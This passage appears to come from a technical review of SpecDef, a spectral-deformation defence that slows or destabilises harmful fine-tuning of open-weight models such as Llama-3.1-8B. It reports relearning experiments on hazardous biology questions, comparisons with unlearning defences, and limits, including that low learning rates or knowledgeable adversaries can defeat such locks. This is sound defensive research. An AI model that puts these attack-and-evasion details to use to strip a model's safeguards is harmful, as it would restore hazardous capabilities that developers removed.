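Whether enlarging B has any guaranteed effect depends on the cosines. Suppose B = diag(1000, 1) and A is a single row of length 1. If A = (1, 0), the product AB has norm 1,000. If A is at 60° to (1, 0), the cosine is ½ and the norm is about 500. If A = (0, 1), the cosine is zero and the norm is 1, so the enlarged singular value has no effect. In a ReLU network this can happen if the units that would pass on the enlarged direction are inactive. SpecDef usually enlarges the top 25 singular values instead of one, which makes it more likely that some of the enlarged directions line up with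 A.

Two linear layers need no such condition, because their sharpness at a minimum depends only on their spectral norms.

The bound also assumes that the model is still far from fitting the new task. As in deep linear networks, the loss Hessian has one part that measures how strongly the weights affect the output and another that is proportional to the error. The theorem bounds only the second part, which goes to zero with the error. In the scalar example, the first part is also large, so the minimum at (10, 0.1) stays sharp. The theorem does not guarantee this for a nonlinear model.

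The published argument that SpecDef satisfies the bound has a gap. It uses a block that multiplies the enlarged layer by its compensating layer, so the two cancel and the block does not grow. The numerical test uses a suitable block, in which the enlarged layer appears alone. In 30 random three-layer ReLU networks with four units per layer, the cosines averaged about 0.5. With ‖B‖ = 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true spectral norm averaged 580. These figures are for the Hessian of the network's output, not of its loss.

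In a large model, alignment has to be measured. Rosati and colleagues altered one matrix at a time in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned it on harmful answers. When they altered an attention layer's value or output matrix, at most 6 per cent of the model's answers were harmful. When they altered one type of matrix in the middle or late feed-forward layers, the share was about 55 per cent. They found query and key matrices less suitable because these often have low rank, which weakens the bound.

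### Relearning experiments

The main experiment starts with versions of Llama from which an earlier method has removed hazardous biological knowledge. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each version on 1,020 questions from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, and measured accuracy on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60 per cent, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) doubled, or the run reached 510 updates.

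They compared SpecDef with ten other defences at five learning rates, using three random seeds. The table gives the mean number of updates to reach 60 per cent for some of these defences.

| Model or defence | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | not reached | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff (unlearning) | not reached | 70 | 50 |
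| TAR (tamper resistance) | not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered training data) | not reported | not reached | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

All ten other defences failed at the highest learning rate. Several looked strong at the lowest rate, so testing at a single rate can be misleading. With SpecDef, perplexity doubled within about ten updates at every rate, and accuracy stayed near 20 per cent, roughly where it had started.

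Rosati and colleagues count divergence as a success for the defence, because an attacker wants a working model. But their theory is about slow convergence, while these runs mostly test instability, which a smaller learning rate might avoid. They respond that even ordinary models did not learn within 510 updates at learning rates below 10⁻⁶, and they choose α large enough that only rates below this threshold are stable. The threshold is an empirical measurement that depends on the length of the run.

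A small experiment gives more direct evidence of slow training. Rosati and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate two intertwined spirals and searched for the best learning rate before and after applying SpecDef. With the Adam optimiser, SpecDef lowered the best rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ and reduced accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data from 81 to 65 per cent.

The multiplier has to be large enough. For the ELM model, α = 2,500 made every run diverge at every learning rate tested. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful answers diverged at every learning rate only with a multiplier of a million, the next value tested after 10,000. For GPT-OSS-20B, a larger language model, 10,000 was enough but 1,000 was not. Small multipliers can even speed up training with adaptive optimisers, so using a small multiplier may be worse than using none.

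### How the stable learning rate falls with α

Experiments on the image generator Stable Diffusion show the trade-off between α and the learning rate most clearly. Rosati and colleagues took a version that could no longer imitate Van Gogh's style, altered all 48 of its cross-attention matrices and tried to retrain it to imitate the style. With α = 10,000, the protection disappeared at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With α = 100,000, it disappeared at 10⁻⁷. With α = 1 million, it remained even at 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate they tested.

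A tenfold increase in α therefore lowered the threshold about tenfold, while in the scalar example it would lower the limit about a hundredfold. The optimiser probably explains the difference. These experiments used AdamW, which rescales the gradient so that each weight changes by roughly η per update, whatever the gradient's size. The enlarged layer multiplies a change in its compensating layer by up to α, so the effect on the output grows like ηα. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient contains another factor of α, so the effect grows like ηα². This is a rough estimate, not a result from the paper.

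The same estimate suggests that Muon should also have this problem, even though its updates have a fixed spectral norm. In the experiments, every Muon run diverged at α = 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian, which estimate curvature, also failed at large enough multipliers.

The number of updates a model needs to relearn material does not show whether its developer removed the underlying information. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested this with plain stochastic gradient descent on the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. The model trained on unfiltered data took a median of 125 updates to reach 60 per cent accuracy on its training questions, and the filtered one took 150. Rescaling the unfiltered model's query and key matrices against each other by a factor of 24 in each direction raised its median to 225 without changing its outputs or knowledge.

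### Costs and limits

SpecDef has little effect on ordinary use of the model. Even with α = 1 billion, scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most one point. Altering ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B takes less than 15 seconds. The inserted layers make the model larger, though. Altering every layer of a small language model increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

SpecDef's greater drawback is that it also obstructs harmless fine-tuning. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, an earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes the method as a global lock on training. Developers often release weights so that others can adapt a model, and the lock removes much of that benefit.

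A more selective defence is possible in linear models. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) studies a linear feature extractor with a trainable linear layer on top. The curvature depends on the angles between the extractor's singular vectors and those of the data covariance. If harmful and harmless data have different covariances, the extractor can slow training on the harmful data while leaving it fast on the harmless data. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest aligning singular values with particular kinds of data in this way, but have not built such a method for large models.

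They also prove that a knowledgeable adversary can undo this kind of defence with modest resources. They distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where someone is. SpecDef could stop a user from accidentally removing a model's safeguards during routine fine-tuning, if the developer accepts that routine fine-tuning will fail too. It may also deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but would not stop a state trying to develop weapons. For security, Rosati and colleagues suggest research on other tools, such as hardware that can prove what software it is running and encryption that controls what users can compute with a model.
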